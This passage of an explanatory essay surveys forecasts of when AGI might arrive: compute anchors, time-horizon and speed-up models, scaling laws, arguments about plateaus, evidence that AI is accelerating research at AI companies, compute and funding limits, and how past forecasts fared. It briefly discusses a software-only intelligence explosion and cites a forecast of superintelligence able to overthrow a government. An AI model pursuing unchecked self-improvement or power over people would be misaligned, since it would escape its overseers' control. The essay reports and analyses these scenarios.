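Before forecasters had a performance trend to extrapolate, they worked mainly from training compute. The best-known example is Biological Anchors, a draft report that Cotra wrote in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy. She used biology to guess how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. A brain that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, performs about 10²⁴ in total. She estimated that all the brains in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹. She weighted these and several figures in between, projected how much compute developers could afford each year, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

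The lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depended heavily on the weight she gave each anchor. Nobody could test whether a brain was the right comparison. Developers have since trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations without producing transformative AI, which is evidence against the lowest anchor but has little bearing on the others.

The AI Futures Project's model also relies on compute, but it estimates how much is needed from the performance of existing AI instead of from biology. It projects "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. An algorithm that needs half the compute for the same result doubles effective compute. The projection includes the effect of AI on AI research. The next step is to estimate how much effective compute would produce an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even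 if that meant losing all its human software engineers.

At first the forecasters answered this with the time horizon alone. They chose the horizon an automated coder would need and estimated how much effective compute would produce it. The spring 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues shows how sensitive the forecast is to such choices. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple formula, starting from 3.1 hours, the first change makes the date 16 months earlier and the second another 6. His median became only about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

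By August the team was dissatisfied with this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder, and that people disagreed strongly about how far growth would exceed an exponential. The METR researcher had found that this second uncertainty alone could move the model's date from 2028 to 2050. So the team added the coding speed-up and company revenue as two more anchors, which are observed quantities used to estimate the effective compute required.

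They prefer the coding speed-up, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to target = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Subtracting 1 from each speed-up gives a ratio of 19 to 1, or about 4.25 doublings. At five months each, those doublings take about 21 months, until May 2028.

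The requirement matters less here than it does for the time horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The current speed-up is a bigger problem, because subtracting 1 from it magnifies small differences when AI is not yet much help. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, which gives a wait of 13 months. An earlier METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, which give waits of 44 to 33 months. METR thought its figures were too low, however, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

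Evidence on the doubling time is just as thin. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters raised this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who felt progress was slower.

For the revenue anchor, the forecasters relate the leading AI developer's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They guess how much a company would earn by the time it had an automated coder, and infer the capability level from that revenue. Revenue is easier to observe than a speed-up, but it also depends on prices and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

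Like the team's November forecasts, the resulting dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so someone who expects regulation or a pause should expect later ones.

### Whether agreement among the anchors is independent evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave almost the same date for an automated coder. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would give, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

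Agreement among the anchors is some reason to trust the result, but less than agreement among three separate forecasts would be. The same person chose the parameters for every anchor, and someone who already expects an automated coder around 2028 may find values that produce that date more plausible. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured such values. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland saw the simple speed-up model's results before setting his parameters for it.

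The anchors also all rely on the same projection of effective compute, so if that projection is too slow, all the dates will be too late. Some of their evidence overlaps too, since a model that is better at coding will probably have a longer time horizon, speed engineers up more and bring in more revenue.

Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of averaging. Suppose the date from each of the three anchors has a standard error of 18 months. If the errors are unrelated, the average has a standard error of about 10 months. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is about 17 months, so the second and third anchors add almost no precision.

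Earlier work by the same team also suggests that judgement tends to come before the model. In the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the timing of the *AI 2027* scenario was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The team finished its numerical timing forecasts late, and they served mainly to explain its reasoning. That is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but it means a model can agree with its author's intuition without either confirming the other.

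In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. If the estimate is right, the August model had a flaw in the part that the anchors share, so agreement among them could not reveal it. METR's figure is uncertain, so the flaw may be smaller than it looks.

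The team responded partly by filtering the model to keep only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers was then February 2027. This date depends on a small and unusual share of the simulations, and it moved later when the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, found that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

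### From the measured quantity to general ability

None of these models tests whether the quantity it extrapolates tracks general ability. METR's tasks come almost entirely from computing, the coding speed-up concerns one occupation, and revenue reflects what customers will pay for. To predict AGI from any of these measures, a forecaster has to assume that AI which reaches a certain level on that measure will also be good at law, management and everything else the definition of AGI covers.

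METR has applied its method to fields other than software. Time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR found similar exponential trends across the fields it studied. If time horizons for screen-based work also double every four months, they will reach a given length 21 to 27 months later than those for software. Forecasters could add that delay to their dates if they could measure a trend for every kind of work.

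Much of people's work is hard to measure this way. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original 2025 data, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, the ones most like real jobs. Models have improved greatly since then, but a version of the problem remains. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that score highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

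Even within AI research, how capable a model appears can depend on how researchers test it. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the ability to judge which research is worth doing, on tasks with checkable answers. When METR's staff judged tests that models had designed, they found none useful. A forecaster who extrapolates from the first result will expect automated research much sooner than one who starts from the second, even if they agree on the doubling time.

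## Whether current AI methods will hit a limit

A trend in AI performance leads to AGI only if whatever drives the trend keeps working long enough. Some researchers think current methods lack something essential, and others expect AI to help find whatever is missing. Forecasters also disagree about when developers will run short of chips, power or money, and about how fast a capable system would change the economy.

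### What scaling laws predict

Models have improved predictably as developers made them larger and trained them on more text, which is the main reason to expect more from current methods. Researchers track this improvement with the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size, data or compute cuts it by about the same percentage as the last. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

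Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a fuller version:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the avoidable loss, which is about 0.25 for a model with 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Making both *N* and *D* ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute and roughly halves the avoidable loss, to about 0.12.

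Optimists can point out that the curve shows no point at which improvement suddenly stops, while sceptics can reply that developers have to multiply their spending for each further gain, and that loss doesn't directly measure ability. The formula doesn't show at what loss a model becomes able to run a project or prove a theorem. It also describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models work longer before they answer, and they have a much shorter record of how those methods scale.

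### The case for a plateau

Under the same formula, a shortage of text would limit the gains from larger models. If *D* stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, no increase in model size could bring the loss below about 1.85. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

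Developers have partly escaped this limit by using text better and generating more of it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a study he had commissioned of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did, mainly because researchers had learned to filter text and produce useful synthetic text. The supply of good data therefore depends on research as well as how much people have written. The study does not show that synthetic text can replace human text indefinitely.

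The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks text is the wrong starting point. He argues that a system needs a world model, an internal model of how its surroundings behave, to predict what its actions will do. In talks he has compared language models with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the child's eyes deliver two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model, but understands far more about physical objects than the model does.

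LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a probability *e* of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, the model completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time and 10,000 steps almost never.

The psychologist Gary Marcus expects neural networks to fail on problems unlike those in their training data. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he called for hybrids that combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. François Chollet, a software engineer, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a skill that took enormous amounts of practice is little evidence of intelligence. In his test, ARC, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by an unfamiliar rule and must apply the rule to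 a new grid.

### How the plateau case has fared

Specific predictions of failure have done badly. Language models scored close to zero on ARC for years, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing time. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance and helped to build harder versions. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, rose almost as fast. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* gave o3's score in 2025 as 20%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

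The mathematics results of autumn 2026 are stronger evidence, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for a model to copy. The Riemann proof also shows where LeCun's formula fails. The formula assumes that nothing catches errors, but Lean rejects any invalid step, so a model that works with it can try again. The first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines. At one uncorrected error per million lines, the chance of getting them all right would have been about one in 36 million. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

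Marcus could still describe Claude and Lean together as the kind of hybrid he recommended, and LeCun could say that number theory requires no understanding of physical objects. Critics could also point out that an expert mathematician guided the work for months. But these objections are narrower than the claim that language models cannot get beyond their training data.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a current method. The critics of 2022 were writing about models that mostly predicted text. Today's models also learn by trial and error, run programs and check their own work. If those additions count as current methods, then current methods have passed several predicted limits. If each counts as a new idea, the critics were right that something was missing but overestimated how hard it would be to find.

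Chollet's point about learning has held up best. A model that needs thousands of practice problems to learn a skill will struggle in a job where the tasks change every week and nobody scores the results. Patel suggests testing how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, since people do this much faster than current models. A model that learned new games as quickly as a person, without special training, would undermine the case for a plateau. The case would be stronger if several generations of models kept improving on problems with checkable answers but barely improved at learning on the job.

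### Whether the last tasks are the hard ones

AI's abilities are very uneven. Patel notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot do his video editor's job. If the remaining abilities are the hardest, rapid progress so far is weak evidence of how long the rest will take.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives two reasons to think they are. The first comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers play checkers like an expert than see and move like a one-year-old. He suggested that evolution had spent far longer refining perception and movement than abstract reasoning, so perception and movement look easy to us only because we already have those skills. The second is that ordinary jobs seldom have the clear right answers on which models train best, and their tasks overlap and depend on context, so a model that writes excellent emails may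 still be unable to follow up on a conversation it never heard.

The effect on forecasts depends on whether abilities improve together. Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and each has a 90% chance of reaching the necessary level by 2030. If they improve independently, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If either all of them reach that level or none do, the chance is 90%. The forecast also depends on how AGI is defined. If the abilities improve independently but AGI requires only nine of the ten, the chance is about 74%.

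Patel argues that abilities do improve together. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most language models, to translate text, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, then found them useful in many other fields. GPT-6 is uneven, but it is much better than GPT-3 at almost everything.

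METR's results support him on computer work. Time horizons for screen-based tasks were much shorter than those for software tasks but grew at a similar rate, which looks like a delay rather than a limit. Progress in physical work is less certain, because robots have to learn from experience that is scarcer and slower to gather. The rate at which AI improves at its weakest relevant tasks is therefore better evidence about AGI than its performance at its strongest ones.

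### Whether AI will speed up its own development

Even if important abilities are missing, AI might help researchers find them sooner. Much of AI research, unlike a video editor's job, has numerical measures to improve, such as the loss on text that a model has not seen. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, objects that choosing the measure is the hard part, because a model can score better on a badly chosen one without becoming more useful. Patel replies that good measures exist and that improvements in learning methods tend to help with many of them at once.

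The best outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, studied its internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

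Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it tracks wider ability.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had earlier suggested that the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview might be temporary, because the model may have used an unusually large amount of compute. METR's conclusion counts against this. METR had seen Anthropic's own compute figures, whereas the earlier analysis could find no reliable figures for recent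 models.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw early signs of this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This finding matters most for what happens next, but outsiders have to take it on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

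### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra pointed out that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from using more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each used to account for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms used to account for two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

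Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times as much labour because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

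That report is hard to take literally. For people to work 12 times as fast, the tasks AI has not sped up, including meetings and waiting for results, must have taken no more than a twelfth of their old working time. Surveys of programmers are a poor guide to speed-ups this large. Controlled trials have problems too. METR (2026) reported in February that its method had become unreliable, partly because developers now run several AI agents at once.

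Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers a more modest account. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

R&D compute is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, not the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute. If labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the change. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits his conclusion that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

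The extra compute also lowers the gain in labour productivity that METR's result implies. If R&D compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms improve two to three times as fast only if labour is 3.5 to 7.4 times as productive. If compute rises in the same proportion as labour productivity, labour needs to be only two to three times as productive. One could still credit AI with the whole effect, since without it the company would have had less reason to buy the compute. But the distinction between labour and compute matters for forecasting, because a company can copy software immediately but has to wait for chips.

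Greenblatt had said beforehand that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe that AI had sped up Anthropic's staff fourfold, which he thought very unlikely at the time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as one where Anthropic would do equally well if its staff had no AI but could each work four hours for every hour that passed. Cotra's estimate easily meets this threshold, but by Tadepalli's account Anthropic may still fall short of it.

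### Evidence from other companies and researchers

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, an article by the news site Decrypt. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company attributed this to more compute and investment in its organisation.

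Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may be compatible. The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) reserves the term for systems that improve themselves without human intervention. AI could be helping Google's researchers a lot while the company's overall pace stays on trend, especially if each advance is harder to find than the last. The internal measurement is better evidence about pace than the interview remark, though it may already be out of date.

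Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not inevitable". According to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), which describes some of the report's experiments, agents that proposed and ran their own experiments closed 97% of a performance gap on one AI safety problem, compared with 23% for two human researchers after a week. When asked for the best next step in real research projects, the models beat the human choice 64% of the time. People kept an advantage in choosing problems, judging whether to believe a result and abandoning dead ends.

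A group of 22 researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, expect automation to go much further. They said in a September 2026 paper that within two years AI could automate most of the complex AI research projects that take people months. According to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), they based this partly on Anthropic's figures. The company estimates that the share of research work AI completed under human supervision rose from about 1% early in the year to 26% in August.

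OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, helped write the paper. They know more than outsiders about how AI research works, but they also have a stake in whether people believe AI is powerful. Sarma and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. If AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, they say, forecasters with longer timelines should revise their assumptions. Anthropic's figure of 26% was about half that threshold.

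### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo part

A November 2026 discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo shows how much depends on whether current AI methods will hit a limit. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises their disagreement as being about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gives 10% to 20% over the next three years.

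Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly in how much they believe in a software-only singularity. In this scenario, better AI uses a fixed stock of chips and data more and more efficiently to improve AI, and the loop continues for many orders of magnitude before it runs out. It might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects weaknesses such as the need for so much training data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

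A simple model makes the disagreement precise. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. Let *k* be the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*k* − 1) times as long as the previous one. Progress accelerates if *k* is 1.2, because each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, but slows if *k* is 0.7, because each takes 35% longer.

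The need for experiments raises the value of *k* required for progress to accelerate. If labour has Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and R&D compute is fixed, the ratio becomes 2^(1/*k* − 0.55), so progress accelerates only if *k* is above about 1.8. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study which found that the biggest past algorithmic advances depended on large increases in compute, which supports Erdil's view. But better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, and automated researchers might find ways to learn more from small experiments. Nobody has a reliable value of *k* for today's AI research, and the past year at Anthropic cannot be used to estimate it if R&D compute was growing too.

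A period in which AI does more of the research while R&D compute stays roughly flat would be most likely to bring Erdil and Kokotajlo closer to agreement. Erdil's estimate would look too low if progress kept speeding up, and Kokotajlo's would look too high if progress settled at about twice the old rate while AI took over most of the work.

Their views were closer than their reputations suggest. Both said the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower one called for serious planning. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas in an earlier interview with Patel he had expected AGI to take another three decades. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots will do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Chollet and Moravec emphasised AI's weaknesses in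 these areas, and even Erdil, the more cautious forecaster, expects them to shrink within about a year.

Others fall between them. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, assuming nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### Chips, power, money and experiments

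If software alone cannot sustain the acceleration, its pace depends on the supply of compute. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024), a study for Epoch AI, estimated how large a single training run could be by 2030 under each of four limits. Electric power would allow about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, chip production about 50,000 times, data about 80,000 times, and the time signals take to move within and between chips about a million times. Power is the tightest limit on these central estimates, but the ranges are wide enough that it could be chip production instead.

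A 10,000-fold increase is still large. Hastings-Woodhouse compares it to the jump from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. Whether it would be enough for AGI depends on who is right in the earlier disagreements about method.

Funding could limit the growth of compute before electricity does. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that computing clusters could cost $1 trillion within about five years, which is probably close to the most the American economy could support. After that, compute could grow only as fast as chips became cheaper and the economy expanded. If compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, as it has recently, a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years, but at 1.5 times a year it takes more than 11. This is why some forecasters expect AGI either by about 2030 or much later.

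Revenue has so far risen fast enough to support more spending. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Part of that acceleration occurred because the faster-growing company became a larger share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5 and 10 times a year, their combined revenue grows 6.75 times in the first year and 8.3 times in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

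Investors can lose confidence even while revenue rises. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December 2026 that the PHLX index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. A long fall would make new data centres harder to finance and delay any milestone that needs much more compute. It would have less effect on milestones that companies could reach with chips they already own.

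Developers might also choose to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

A ceiling on what one model can do would not necessarily limit what many copies can do together. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 Google DeepMind paper, considers human-level AI that never gets any smarter. In the paper's example, as reported in 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), 1,000 copies multiply tenfold each year and reach 100 million after five years. The paper argues that this many copies could amount to superintelligence, although it also lists six barriers. The argument assumes that human-level AI has already been reached. Tenfold yearly growth also needs ever more compute or much greater efficiency, so the argument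 cannot show how to overcome a shortage of compute or efficiency gains.

Outside AI research, physical experiments may limit progress more than compute does. A drug trial takes time however clever its designers are. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that several people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, which suggests that discoveries depend on more than individual brilliance. Compute is therefore likely to be the first limit on automated AI research, where most experiments run on chips, while physical testing is likely to be the first limit in medicine and robotics.

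### How fast capability changes the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, believe that people overestimate how directly AI capability leads to economic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Like Sarma and colleagues, they divide this process into several stages. They argue that faster progress in methods does not remove the delays in later stages.

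Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from work where mistakes can do serious harm. They cite a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. After such failures, hospitals and regulators have good reason to demand long trials. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it helped with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

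They also doubt that capability alone gives an AI system power over people. In a 2025 debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan argued that AI would be powerful but controllable and slow to reshape society. Their main policy proposal is resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand shocks.

The strongest counterargument is that AI could itself remove some of the delays. To benefit from electricity, factory owners had to rebuild their plants and retrain workers. An AI system that could do a whole remote job would require much less of this, and a new company could use such systems from the start instead of reorganising an old one. At least one workplace has adopted AI very quickly. Claude wrote less than 10% of Anthropic's code in early 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026.

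But Anthropic is an unusually favourable case. Its staff understand AI better than almost anyone, they can check code automatically, and no regulator has to approve each change. Its experience suggests how fast adoption can be with few obstacles, and hospitals or courts will probably take much longer. The normal-technology view would be hard to defend if a heavily regulated industry handed most of a profession's work to AI within two or three years. It would look stronger if models went on completing week-long projects for years with little effect on productivity across the economy.

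Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies less well to AI research than to most other work. An AI company can use a new model internally as soon as it exists, long before selling it to a hospital. Research could therefore accelerate rapidly inside a few companies while almost everything else changed slowly, at least until AI could overcome the remaining obstacles itself.

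## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

People have been predicting AI's progress since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed, though nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet. The best-known early predictions were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

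In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked much like the non-experts', and both looked like older predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after they made their predictions. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the study could not measure accuracy directly, but it gave little reason to trust an expert's date over anyone else's. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, although a cautious reader of the earlier record might have concluded that AI would arrive later than its researchers expected.

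### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favourable picture. It covers 421 people, recruited mainly through the website AI Digest, who made forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year in advance. The table combines their median answers with later forecasts by Todd and others.

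| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming problems), end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | At least 33% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
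| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

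Some of these errors are hard to measure. Todd gives the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53%, but Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported 33%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the 95% confidence interval around 33% runs from about 15% to 58%. The experts had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030, so their forecast was too low whichever score is right.

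The time horizon forecasts probably did worse than the table suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability, and the median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Naam's estimate from benchmarks was already 26.7 hours in September 2026. If that is roughly right, Todd's own forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was also much too low, though in October he thought it was on track.

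The AI Digest group predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly, partly because they were inclined to expect rapid progress and partly because some of them made their forecasts after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score of 24% overtook the median pre-announcement forecast within weeks. Later forecasts were much higher.

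Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% reflects about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller.

The top score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. In log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), that is a rise from −3.9 to −0.4. Another nine months at that rate would have brought the log-odds to about 2.1, or a score of 89%. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. The same method would have failed on SWE-bench Verified, where some forecasters expected scores to keep climbing steeply but progress slowed. Epoch AI could not fully explain why.

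Revenue grew faster than even people who expected a lot from AI had forecast. The AI Digest survey gave its respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only about a fifth of the gap between forecast and outcome. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew almost fivefold.

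The same respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

### The surprise in mathematics

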